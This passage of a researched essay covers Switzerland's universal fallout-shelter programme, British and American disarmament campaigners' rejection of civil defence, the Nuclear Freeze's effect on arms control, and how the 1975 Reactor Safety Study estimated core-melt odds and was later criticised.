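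All-hazards planning gave the country a permanent emergency service, with staff who get regular practice. It is much less suited to providing what only a nuclear war would require, such as shielded basements with weeks of food for millions of people, because ordinary disasters give no one a reason to pay for them. The federal government no longer stocks public fallout shelters. FEMA advises people to go into the nearest solid building after a nuclear explosion and stay there for at least a day. FEMA also runs Mount Weather, and Raven Rock is still a military command post.

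## Switzerland's shelters for the whole population

Switzerland gave almost every resident a place in a shelter, the kind of program American presidents could not persuade Congress to pay for. Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster, reported in 2026 that the country has about 370,000 shelters with room for more than nine million people.

Only about 5,000 of the Swiss shelters are public. Most of the others are concrete rooms for five to fifty people under houses and blocks of flats, according to *Shelters for the population* by the Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS). Each has a blast door, an emergency exit and a ventilation system that can filter out radioactive dust, gas and germs. In peacetime people use them as cellars or hobby rooms, but the owner must be able to clear the room and set up bunks and dry toilets within five days.

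### The duty to build

In 1959 Swiss voters approved a constitutional article on civil defence. Parliament passed a civil defence law in March 1962. The law took effect on 1 January 1963, the same day the government created a federal office to run the system, according to Bevölkerungsschutz's *Im Wandel der Zeit* (2013). A second law, passed in October 1963, required private owners to build shelters and municipalities to build public ones where private shelters were impractical. The government adopted the principle of one shelter place for every inhabitant only in its 1971 plan, after builders had been adding shelters for several years.

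The rule still works in much the same way. If a municipality has too few places, anyone who puts up a large enough residential building must include a shelter, equip it and maintain it. If there are already enough places, or a shelter is technically impossible, the owner pays a levy for each place instead. The levy pays for public shelters and for renewing old ones.

This spreads the cost over decades and hides most of it in the price of new homes. Unlike the American programmes, private shelters in Switzerland did not depend on a yearly budget vote, so opponents had to change the law to stop them. The federal government did subsidise construction for years, though, and a 1984 communiqué cited by Swissinfo put spending on shelters at half a billion francs a year.

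A shelter with 25 to 200 places costs on average 1,400 francs more per place than an ordinary cellar of the same size, according to *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), the explanation of the new shelter rules by the defence ministry (VBS). At that price, nine million places would cost about 12.6 billion francs extra. Spread over sixty years, that is 210 million francs a year, or about 23 francs for each of today's residents.

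Even a small risk would justify spending that much. If the chance of a nuclear attack or heavy fallout is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of needing a shelter during the forty years that most shelter equipment lasts is about 4 percent. If a shelter saved one occupant in four, each life saved would cost about 140,000 francs in expectation. Upkeep and people not reaching their shelter in time would raise the cost, but the figure is still far below what American regulators often accept for preventing a death.

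The moral hazard objection is also much weaker for Switzerland than for the United States or the Soviet Union. Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, so its leaders could not start a nuclear war however safe they felt.

### The Sonnenberg test

The largest and least typical Swiss shelter was in two motorway tunnels under the Sonnenberg, a hill in Lucerne. The city's building department suggested this use in 1964, while engineers were planning the motorway. The old town and the left bank of the river had too few shelter places, partly because property owners there were not required to add them. A consultant concluded that the tunnels could hold 20,000 people, about a third of the city's population.

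In June 1969 Lucerne's voters approved a net contribution of 5.9 million francs to a shelter in the Sonnenberg tunnel, with 53.8 percent in favour, according to the city government's report *Redimensionierung, Umnutzung und Rückbau der Grossschutzraumanlage „Sonnenbergtunnel“* (Stadt Luzern, 2005). Bishop (2016) writes in *Inside Switzerland's largest nuclear bunker* that the shelter opened in October 1976 and cost 40 million francs in total. Federal and cantonal subsidies covered most of the cost.

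Each person would have had about one square metre in a compartment for 64 people. A seven-storey cavern next to the tunnels held an emergency hospital and a command post. The tunnel doors were 1.5 metres thick and weighed 350 tonnes. Swissinfo reports that engineers designed them to withstand a one-megaton bomb exploding a kilometre away.

In 1987 the city tested the shelter in a large-scale exercise called "Ant". *Sonnenberg bunker is drawing attention due to the war in Ukraine* (Herzog, 2022) reports that the plan was to set up 10,000 bunks in one of the tunnels within a week, but the trolleys for moving equipment got stuck in the corridors. Worse, one of the four doors would not close properly, which would have let in blast and contaminated air.

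The city first responded by cutting the official capacity to 17,000. In the 1990s it learned that the shelter needed repairs costing about 10 million francs, on top of 250,000 francs a year for upkeep. In 2005 the city parliament voted to give up the tunnels and turn the cavern into an ordinary public shelter for 2,000 people, who Herzog writes could move in within 24 hours.

Until then, the tunnels had made Lucerne look better protected than it was. The city counted 68,636 places for 57,491 residents, or 119 percent coverage. But nearly half of those places, including the 17,000 in the tunnels, were in older shelters that needed renewal. Places that fully met the standard covered only 61 percent of residents. After the change, the city had places for 93 percent, including those in shelters that needed renewal. National coverage figures may also overstate protection, because they can include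 places in shelters whose equipment no longer works.

Much of what failed at Sonnenberg was specific to its design, which required closing a motorway and moving thousands of beds. A basement shelter for thirty people requires neither, but it may also fail to protect people if its equipment is old. Although inspectors visit ordinary shelters at least every ten years, the ministry admits that an inspection cannot fully establish whether old equipment would work. A sealed gas filter, for instance, may look intact when it no longer protects anyone.

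Residents may not know where to go either. The authorities assign people to shelters but generally do not publish the assignments until the security situation requires it. Zora Schelbert, who guides visitors around Sonnenberg, told Herzog she had asked which shelter was hers and never got a reply.

### Neutrality, militia service and the critics

Foreign visitors to Sonnenberg often ask why a neutral country was so afraid of being attacked. Neutrality gave Switzerland a reason to build shelters, because it could not count on allies to defend it, and staying out of a war would not have kept out fallout from bombs dropped on neighbouring countries.

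Switzerland also relied on a militia army of part-time citizen soldiers, and treated the protection of civilians as part of the same defence. In a parliamentary question of December 1986, Bonny called an army without such protection unthinkable (*Zivilschutz. Vollzugsprobleme*, 1987). Compulsory civil defence service provided people to run the larger shelters.

The main parties have shared the federal government since 1959, so they had little to gain from making shelters a party issue. Public support may have been weaker than how long the system has lasted suggests. When Lucerne's voters were asked to approve a specific sum for Sonnenberg, nearly half voted against it.

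Civil defence drew two kinds of criticism in the 1980s. Bonny supported it but thought the authorities were carrying it out badly, and pointed to complaints from the leaders of a recent military exercise. Critics on the left and in the peace movement questioned its purpose. One of them was Hansjörg Braunschweig, a Social Democratic member of parliament. A month after a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine in November 1986, Braunschweig (1987), in *Zivilschutz und Umweltkatastrophen*, asked the government to shift civil defence from preparing for war to protecting people from environmental disasters and preventing them.

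Braunschweig had a point, since the chemical fire, unlike the war, had happened. But a similar change had weakened American preparations for nuclear war. Switzerland allowed people to use its shelters in other emergencies but kept armed conflict as their main purpose. Keeping that purpose probably helped preserve the shelters, because floods and chemical fires would not have justified a blast door under every block of flats.

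Sweden and Finland came closest to Swiss coverage, which Swissinfo put at 114 percent for 2006. It reported 7.2 million places in Sweden, enough for about 81 percent of the population, and 3.4 million in Finland, enough for about 70 percent. Both countries were then outside military alliances and had built shelters into ordinary buildings for decades, so comparing them with Switzerland does not show whether non-alignment or the building practice mattered more. Austria and Ireland were also neutral, but their coverage must have been lower if Sweden and Finland ranked next after Switzerland. So neutrality helps explain why the Swiss wanted shelters for everyone, but it was not enough to produce them. The building rule better explains how the Swiss got so many.

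### Keeping the shelters usable

For a long time the Swiss authorities considered an armed conflict unlikely and worried more about natural and industrial disasters, according to BABS's *Dachstrategie Schutzbauten* (2025), the federal strategy for shelters. During this period, in 2011, parliament considered abolishing the building duty, but kept it after the Fukushima reactor accident in Japan that March. A revision that year limited it to buildings with 38 or more rooms, according to The Swiss Times' *Switzerland to phase out private bomb shelters*. Owners of smaller buildings paid the levy instead.

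The levy then fell behind the cost of construction. In 2012 the government set it at 400 to 800 francs per place and did not raise it for more than a decade. A building with 38 rooms needs about 25 places. By the time a place cost 1,400 francs to build, an owner who had to build a shelter spent about 35,000 francs, while one who was allowed to pay the levy instead owed at most 20,000. Many cantons charged less than they could have, and some of the money went to other purposes.

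The rule that spared politicians from voting on the cost of the shelters every year also made it easy for them to neglect maintenance. At the end of 2022 the cantons' levy funds held about 880 million francs, or less than 100 francs for each shelter place. Nobody can say whether that is enough to renew the shelters, because BABS has no reliable figures on their age and condition. Most cantons have said they do not want to cover any shortfall.

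BABS and the cantons began working on a new strategy in 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made the subject urgent. The government approved new rules on 22 October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to BABS's *Faktenblatt Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025). The levy is now 1,400 francs per place nationwide. The homeowners' association had wanted 465 to 930 francs, but most parties, cantons and other groups that responded to the consultation broadly welcomed the changes.

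Cantons can now apply the duty to smaller buildings again in areas with too few shelter places. Owners who extend or convert a building to create more living space must also build a shelter or, in most cases, pay the levy. Municipalities have to put bunks and toilets in public shelters that lack them.

Once an inspection finds that a shelter is at least forty years old, most of its equipment must be replaced within five years. Since inspections can be ten years apart, some equipment could be nearly 55 years old when it is replaced. BABS also wants to phase out very small shelters where possible, because they are expensive to renew for the number of people they protect. These shelters contain about 700,000 places, many of which the cantons will have to replace.

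The government's own facilities depend on the ordinary budget. The ministry wants to renew about 200 old command posts and bases for civil defence teams, which would cost 220 million francs over fifteen years, but its current budget would provide only 135 million. Civil defence is also short of people. From January 2026 the government raised the age limit for compulsory service from 36 to 40, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to raise maximum civil defence age to 40* reported.

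The war in Ukraine also showed a weakness in the original plan, which assigns people to shelters near their homes and allows five days to get them ready. Missiles and drones can arrive with very little warning while many people are at work, and 29 percent of Swiss residents commute to another municipality. BABS therefore wants extra shelters in places such as stations, garages and tunnels. These would protect people from conventional weapons but not from fallout or gas. BABS has not yet decided how many people they should hold and has no estimate of their cost.

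## The British and American disarmament movements and their refusal of civil defence

Most Swiss people accepted their country's shelters, and critics there mainly wanted civil defence to deal with other dangers. But in Britain and the United States, the largest movements concerned with nuclear war rejected civil defence almost completely. They wanted to prevent a war by abolishing nuclear weapons, or at least by stopping the production of new ones. Many of their members thought that preparing for a war would make it more likely.

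British campaigners also distrusted civil defence because of how their government had planned it. In *Politics after a Nuclear Crisis* (1990), Brian Martin, a social scientist in Australia, writes that Britain, unlike Sweden and Switzerland, had many shelters for officials but offered the public very little protection. He adds that British training exercises often dealt more with dissent at home than with an enemy.

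### The secret bunkers

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in 1958 and became known for its Easter marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. A smaller group, the Committee of 100, preferred civil disobedience. In 1963, activists associated with the committee broke into a government bunker at Warren Row, near Reading, and copied the documents they found.

The bunker was one of the "regional seats of government", from which officials would keep order and control the remaining supplies after a nuclear attack. Hardly anyone outside the government knew about the seats. The intruders, who called themselves Spies for Peace, sent 4,000 copies of a pamphlet to newspapers, politicians and campaigners. It listed the regional seats and their telephone numbers. That Easter several hundred people left the Aldermaston march to picket the bunker. Officials advised the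 press to stop covering the story. The police arrested several people but never caught the original spies.

The pamphlet called the bunker a centre for military government, not civil defence, and objected that nobody had elected its staff or publicly debated their powers. It also claimed that a NATO exercise in September 1962 had shown that the public services could not cope with an attack and that the whole system would fail. The system could be both dictatorial and ineffective, since a government might well be able to arrest people after a war and still be unable to feed them.

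### Protect and Survive

The protests of the late 1950s and early 1960s concentrated on fallout from weapons tests. In 1963 a treaty ended most tests in the atmosphere, and CND lost much of its support, although testing continued underground. CND revived around 1980, after NATO decided to base American cruise missiles in Western Europe, including about 160 in Britain.

By then the government had a booklet called *Protect and Survive*, which it planned to give the public three or four days before an attack. The booklet told families to build a refuge indoors from old doors and planks, cover it with sandbags, books and heavy furniture, and stay inside for 14 days with food, water, a radio and a portable toilet.

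Michael Howard, professor of the history of war at Oxford, thought Britain needed much more than this. In a letter to The Times in January 1980, he argued that the cruise missiles made a limited Soviet strike on Britain "highly possible". If the strike caused enough political turmoil, the government could not retaliate, and its threat to do so would not be believable. He therefore considered large-scale civil defence an indispensable part of deterrence.

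The historian E. P. Thompson answered Howard in *Protest and Survive* (1980), a pamphlet that CND and the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation published. Thompson thought Howard had revealed that civil defence shelters were really meant to keep the survivors of the first strike calm enough for the government to fire its remaining weapons. He expected a much heavier Soviet attack to follow.

Thompson also doubted that civil defence could protect many people. He argued that Britain was too small to evacuate its cities, and that a strike on scattered missile sites would hit towns as well. If people moved underground, armies would build weapons to reach them there. He cited Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, who had written that even an attack on purely military targets would kill millions of civilians. Thompson concluded, "Protest is the only realistic form of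 civil defence."

Yet he also mentioned a calculation by two Conservative members of Parliament that effective measures could cut British deaths from about 35 million to 20 million. Thompson agreed that 15 million was a substantial number, but replied that 20 million deaths would still cause the turmoil Howard feared, and that nobody was planning measures on the necessary scale. Neither point is a good reason to oppose such measures. If the chance of war was 0.1 percent a year, they would save an expected 15,000 lives a year. They would reduce expected deaths unless they made war more than 1.75 times as likely.

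British shelters seem unlikely to have had such a large effect. Thompson complained that American officers would decide where the missiles went, and that Parliament did not know whether Britain would have any control over their launch. If he was right to worry, British leaders had limited influence over whether a war began.

The moral hazard objection is stronger for what might happen after a first strike, because Howard openly wanted civil defence to make retaliation possible. He expected this to deter a Soviet attack, while Thompson expected it to turn a limited war into a general one. Both effects are plausible, and neither man had evidence about which would be larger.

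Thompson's own programme would have served part of the purpose of civil defence. He wanted Britain to refuse the cruise missiles, close its nuclear bases, give up its own nuclear weapons and help to create a nuclear-free zone in Europe. He and Howard agreed that the missiles would attract an attack, so keeping them out might have reduced British deaths in a war that started elsewhere. Thompson admitted that his plan would not remove the danger of a confrontation outside Europe, but he thought it offered "a small hope of European survival".

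### The boycott of Hard Rock

CND's supporters had more power over civil defence than over missiles, because the government needed county councils to carry out its plans, under which each county's chief executive would have taken control of the county after an attack. Labour gained several county councils in May 1981, and many councils declared themselves nuclear-free zones. The party's national leaders had been less opposed to nuclear weapons. In January 1980 its defence spokesman, William Rodgers, had told Parliament that modernising NATO's nuclear forces in Europe was essential.

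The Home Office was planning a national civil defence exercise called Hard Rock for 29 September to 5 October 1982, the biggest of its kind since the 1960s. Two days after the 1981 election results, an official wrote to eleven chief executives, asking them to commit their authorities to taking part and to reply within a fortnight. By October 1981, Cleveland, Derbyshire, South Yorkshire and West Yorkshire had refused, according to Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament.

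About half of the councils eventually refused, according to Subterranea Britannica's *Civil Defence in the 1980s*. The two sides counted refusals differently. Hansard records that when a Labour MP said every Welsh county had refused, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that three of the eight had taken part in the planning.

On 14 July 1982 the home secretary, William Whitelaw, postponed the civil defence exercise Hard Rock. He blamed the state of local planning and said he was considering changes to the regulations (Hansard, 1982). According to Statewatch's summary (1991), the next day's newspapers blamed a council boycott that CND had supported. A week later a minister promised, without giving a date, that the exercise would go ahead once local planning was satisfactory (Hansard, 1982), but it never took place.

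The exercise had assumed, very optimistically, that the attack would spare almost every major city, American base and important military target, as Duncan Campbell (1982) pointed out in *Bad Day at Hard Rock*. Computer analysis at two British universities suggested that even this attack would kill or severely injure 12 million people.

Councils could reasonably object to rehearsing for such an unlikely kind of attack. But by the same estimate, more than 40 million people would have been left needing food, clean water and protection from fallout, and councils would have had to organise much of this. The boycott stopped a misleading exercise but did not replace it with a better plan. Some Welsh councils published their own information about nuclear war, mainly to contradict the government's. The boycott did not stop the missiles either, and the first arrived in Britain in late 1983.

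### Martin's case for preparing anyway

Martin shared the peace movement's aims but thought it was wrong to refuse to prepare for nuclear war. His 1982 article *How the peace movement should be preparing for nuclear war* argues that the movement was far too weak to abolish nuclear weapons within a few years, and that even a small yearly risk of war adds up over time. He concluded that the movement needed a plan in case it failed to prevent a war.

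He was especially worried about repression. During or after a nuclear crisis, governments might declare emergencies, detain trade unionists and opposition leaders, and perhaps introduce military rule, even in countries that had not been bombed. The public might be furious with its leaders, but only organised groups could use that anger. Without such groups, the people who had run the arms race might also run the recovery and prepare for the next war.

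Most of the preparations Martin proposed were cheap. He said peace groups should spread skills widely so that they could carry on if the police arrested their leaders, and should keep manual typewriters and radios that did not need mains electricity. Factory workers could practise disabling their machines, and neighbours could practise hiding dissidents and removing street signs. He also suggested planning to occupy the shelters that officials had reserved for themselves, and considered what people should do if a submarine with nuclear missiles came looking for a port after the war.

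Martin agreed with Thompson that governments liked to talk about protection because it distracted people from the causes of war. But he thought peace groups should know the basics of sheltering and first aid. Vague fears would make it harder to keep campaigning in an emergency, and people worried about survival might listen to a group that could advise them. Protest might also fail, and he asked whether Danish Jews had been wrong to escape from the Nazis when they could have stayed and protested.

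He replied similarly to doctors who said that nobody could treat the casualties of a nuclear war. He wrote that they were right to want prevention but wrong to assume that only professionals could care for the injured, because people who knew basic first aid and hygiene could do a great deal.

Martin answered the moral hazard objection by arguing that the right preparations would make leaders feel less safe. If a nuclear war was likely to remove them from power, they would be more reluctant to risk one. He believed that fear of the political consequences was already the main reason nuclear states had avoided war.

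This is the weakest part of Martin's argument. Activists' preparations are unlikely to deter a leader who would accept the loss of his capital city, and Martin gives no example of such preparations changing a government's decision. The claim is more plausible for a limited nuclear attack on a distant country, because the attacking government would still face its own public.

The rest of his case doesn't depend on this deterrent effect, because knowing how to shelter from fallout could save lives even if it didn't influence politicians. The moral hazard objection also has little force here, because teaching first aid in a neighbourhood doesn't make a president any safer.

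Hardly anyone seems to have taken up Martin's proposal. In the late 1990s a small Australian group, Schweik Action Wollongong, published exercises for improving communication within groups, but these covered only a small part of the proposal. By Martin's account, most activists were still avoiding the subject twenty years after his article. The Posadists had organised in secret to survive repression, but they welcomed nuclear war. The Swedish government may have come closest, by including some training in civilian resistance to an invader in its defence plans.

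One reason for this lack of interest was that campaigners often described nuclear war as the end of humanity, and advice on surviving it would have contradicted that message. Martin (1982), in *Critique of nuclear extinction*, found little or no scientific support for the belief in extinction. He suggested several reasons why people held it, including exaggeration to stimulate action and the view that planning was defeatist. Research on nuclear winter later gave the belief a stronger basis, but in 1990 Martin still expected a global war to kill some hundreds of millions of people and leave billions alive.

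### The Freeze

The same belief was common in the American movement. Jonathan Schell's best-selling book *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) rejected the idea that people could survive a nuclear war, and many activists opposed Reagan's evacuation plans. But the largest American campaign, the Freeze, concentrated on one demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

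Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed a nuclear freeze to peace groups in 1979. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, quoted in *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt "an immediate, mutual freeze" on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The freeze would also cover new missiles and aircraft for delivering these weapons.

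A freeze was easy to explain and did not require Americans to disarm first, whereas CND wanted Britain to give up its weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. But a freeze would leave more than 50,000 existing weapons in place, so a war would be nearly as deadly as before. Its immediate value depended on making war less likely, for instance by preventing the deployment of accurate new missiles that might tempt one side to strike first. Forsberg also hoped that a freeze would lead to deep cuts.

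The campaign started with local votes and had reached Congress within three years.

| Date | Where people voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | 62 towns in western Massachusetts | Passed in 59 |
| March 1982 | 180 Vermont town meetings | Passed in 88 percent |
| Autumn 1982 | 10 states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties | Passed in 9 states and all but 3 local votes |
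| May 1983 | US House of Representatives | Passed by 278 to 149 |

On 12 June 1982, about a million people marched in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. That autumn, ballots on a nuclear freeze covered about a third of the American electorate. The freeze campaign also collected more than 2.3 million signatures. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, it won the support of mainstream religious, professional and labour organisations as well as nearly all peace groups.

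These votes are good evidence that people were worried about the arms race, but weaker evidence of what voters would have accepted in a treaty. Polls found majorities in favour of a freeze but not of one that left the Soviet Union ahead, and the two sides disagreed about who was ahead. Even McGeorge Bundy, a critic of Reagan's policies, thought the issues too complicated for a freeze to settle.

Some of the fiercest opponents of the Freeze had a religious reason to dislike it. In a 1980 pamphlet about Armageddon, the evangelical preacher Jerry Falwell described a coming nuclear war and promised that saved Christians would be spared it. He later bought full-page advertisements against the Freeze in more than 70 newspapers. Another television preacher, James Robison, called it heresy to teach peace before the return of Christ. Like the Posadists, they expected the catastrophe to end well for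 their own side, although Falwell also made the ordinary argument that a freeze would leave the country weak.

The Reagan administration treated the Freeze as a serious political threat. In 1982 it set up a group of officials from several departments to win back public opinion and sent speakers to oppose the state ballot measures. That autumn Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest protesters, and that foreign agents had helped start the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet control.

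The campaign began to lose momentum in 1983, when the Republican majority in the Senate blocked a freeze resolution. The Democrats put the Freeze in their 1984 platform, but Walter Mondale, their presidential candidate, lost to Reagan in a landslide. Press coverage had already fallen sharply. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group to form what became Peace Action.

### Did the protests change policy?

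The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to the Freeze, but in December 1987 they signed a treaty to eliminate their ground-based intermediate-range missiles, including the cruise missiles in Britain. A treaty to cut long-range weapons followed in 1991. For the weapons they covered, both treaties went further than a freeze, because they required the two countries to give up missiles they already had.

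The historian Lawrence Wittner thinks protest helped bring this about. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, he finds the first signs of its influence in early 1981, when West European leaders pressed the new administration to resume talks on intermediate-range missiles. Protest was growing in their countries, so the European movements probably deserve more credit than the Freeze, which held its first national conference only that March.

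The evidence for the Freeze's influence is better from 1982. In April, the month after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying in public that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He also told protesters against nuclear war that he was with them. Robert McFarlane, who became his national security adviser the next year, later recalled that the administration had feared losing support in Congress for its new weapons and thought the campaign might hurt Reagan at the next election.

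Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, said his new foreign policy had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, and his advisers said much the same. Gorbachev had an obvious reason to flatter Western campaigners, but he also made large concessions that few people had expected of a Soviet leader.

Other accounts give the movement much less credit. *Nuclear Freeze Movement*, an encyclopedia article, describes how Reagan took over the debate by proposing arms cuts that went beyond a freeze. It also criticises the American campaign for coordinating poorly with the Europeans. Reagan feared nuclear war himself and believed an American build-up would force the Soviet Union to negotiate because the Soviet economy could not keep up. ZNetwork quotes George Bush as saying the Cold War would still be going on if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers".

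The build-up may help explain why Soviet leaders wanted an agreement, but it doesn't explain why Reagan wanted one. He had opposed every nuclear arms agreement earlier presidents negotiated, and a president who was winning an arms race could have continued it. He wanted an agreement partly because he feared nuclear war, and probably also because of public pressure.

The timing of the treaties suggests that Gorbachev mattered more than the Freeze. The campaign was strongest in 1982 and 1983, when Reagan had no Soviet partner to negotiate with. Three Soviet leaders died in the roughly two and a half years before Gorbachev took office. By 1987, when the INF Treaty was signed, the campaign had been declining for four years. The protests probably changed what Reagan said and made it politically harder for him to refuse talks, but without Gorbachev there might have been no treaty.

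A researcher on a summer project with the Existential Risk Alliance estimated that protest raised the chance of Reagan's move towards arms control by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the later treaties by 5 to 15 points. A 30-point effect could mean, for example, that Reagan had a 70 percent chance of changing course with the protests and 40 percent without them.

These numbers are one researcher's judgement and don't come from a statistical model. The researcher spent only a few hours on each historical case, warned that the readings might be wrong, and disclosed having taken part in protests about AI.

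In 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. This remark is the researcher's best evidence, and it suggests that public pressure was on Reagan's mind.

The project also relied on a change in Reagan's rhetoric, from accusing the protesters of being dupes to telling them he was on their side. But Reagan expressed his sympathy first, in April 1982, and made the accusations that October and November, when the Freeze was on the ballot. He seems to have been trying both to calm the public and to defeat the campaign, which shows that he took it seriously but not that it had changed his mind. The lower estimate for the treaties seems reasonable, but for Reagan's own shift, a range that started closer to zero would fit the evidence better.

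## The movement against nuclear power and the odds of a reactor accident

The disarmament movements seldom had to argue with an official figure for the chance of nuclear war, but the movement against nuclear power faced a precise official figure for the chance of a reactor accident. In 1975 the American government calculated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of a core melt, an accident in which the fuel overheats, melts and can release radioactive material. Opponents did not believe such figures, and in Germany they eventually got every reactor closed. Economists have since estimated how many people died from the smoke of the extra coal burned to replace nuclear power.

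### How the Reactor Safety Study got its figure

The first official estimates of the odds of a reactor accident were little more than guesses. In 1957 Congress was considering a bill on insurance for nuclear plants and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that an accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact number.

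By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had better methods for calculating how complex machines fail. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that officials at the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. They hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study, and about 60 people worked on it over three years. The NRC, which had by then taken over regulating reactors, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

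American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years, with no core melt, so Rasmussen's team had no accidents to count. Instead, the team split a possible accident into steps, much as Hellman later did with nuclear war. An "event tree" starts with one failure, such as a large pipe break that drains the cooling water. It then branches on whether the electricity stays on, the emergency cooling works, the filters and sprays remove radioactivity from the air, and the containment building holds. Four yes-or-no branches give 16 paths, and the team crossed out the impossible ones, such as those in which pumps ran without power.

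The probability of a sequence of failures is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000 a year. Adding the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a melted core gives the total yearly chance of a meltdown.

The team used "fault trees" to estimate how often a whole system fails. These trace a failure back to its possible causes, ending in small events for which records exist, such as a stuck valve or an operator's mistake. Most of the failure rates came from other industries, including coal plants and chemical works, and were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100.

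The total came to about 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for the 100 reactors the country expected to have by 1980. The team thought most melts would do little harm outside the plant. In its executive summary, it put the chance that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year, the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many.

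That comparison covered only people who would die soon after an accident. By the study's own figures, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would kill fewer than ten people quickly but cause about 170 potentially fatal cancers a year for several decades, or about 5,000 cases over thirty years.

### The Lewis review and three accidents

Critics attacked the study at once. In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had already obtained and released one suppressed official accident study, published its own evaluation, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*. That July the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

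Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but said the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. It might be too low because the team had mishandled common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once, or too high because the team gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Lewis and colleagues also thought the executive summary, the part most people read, was misleading.

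In a January 1979 statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the NRC said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. Industry reviewers disagreed with Lewis about whether the estimate was too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's estimate of the average risk was probably 12 times too high, but it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

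Wider error bars raise the expected risk, as with the flawed calculations that Ord and colleagues described. A 10 percent chance that the true rate is ten times the estimate would nearly double the average, while a 10 percent chance that it is a tenth of the estimate would lower the average by only 9 percent. Opponents were therefore right to count the uncertainty against reactors, though a very small risk may still be small after it doubles.

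In March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement, about half of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A stuck valve let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study's figure implied only about a 1 percent chance that any of the 50 or so reactors running when it came out would melt down that soon. But the study had also identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting them. The fault trees had been useful for finding weak points, even though nobody could trust the overall probability calculated from them.

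The world has had roughly 400 power reactors for most of the time since the 1980s. If each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year, they would average 400 ÷ 20,000 = 0.02 core melts a year, or one every 50 years. Three major accidents have happened in the half-century since the study, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Together they destroyed or badly damaged five cores. If the study's figure had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 8 percent.

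So the figure was probably too low for the world as a whole, but three accidents are too few to say by how much. The study put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five either way, and at the top of that range 400 reactors would have an accident every ten years. The study also covered only American water-cooled reactors, while Chernobyl had a very different design and no Western-style containment building.

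Fukushima is better evidence for what Lewis and colleagues said about failures with a common cause. In the study's example of a fault tree, a plant loses its alternating current only if both the outside grid and its own diesel generators fail. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is 1 in 10,000. But if a flood with a 1 in 500 chance of happening that year would knock out both, the chance of losing both is at least 1 in 500. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the grid connection, the tsunami it caused flooded most of the generators, and three cores melted.

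### The liability cap

American opponents also cited the industry's insurance as evidence against nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 originally capped payments for an accident at $560 million, about 8 percent of the damage Brookhaven had calculated. The government was to pay most of that $560 million.

The industry now pays for much more. Owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a pool, which brings the total to over $16 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), they would pay no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so victims might wait years for some of the money. Congress would have to approve any compensation above the combined total.

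Opponents asked why an industry with one-in-a-million accidents needed such protection. By the 1957 figures, covering the $7 billion accident would have cost insurers an average of only about $7,000 per reactor per year. Their reluctance shows that they did not trust the figures enough to risk their companies on them. But even an insurer that fully believed the figures might have refused, because one accident could have bankrupted it. The cap is therefore better evidence of how large and uncertain the loss was than of how likely it was.

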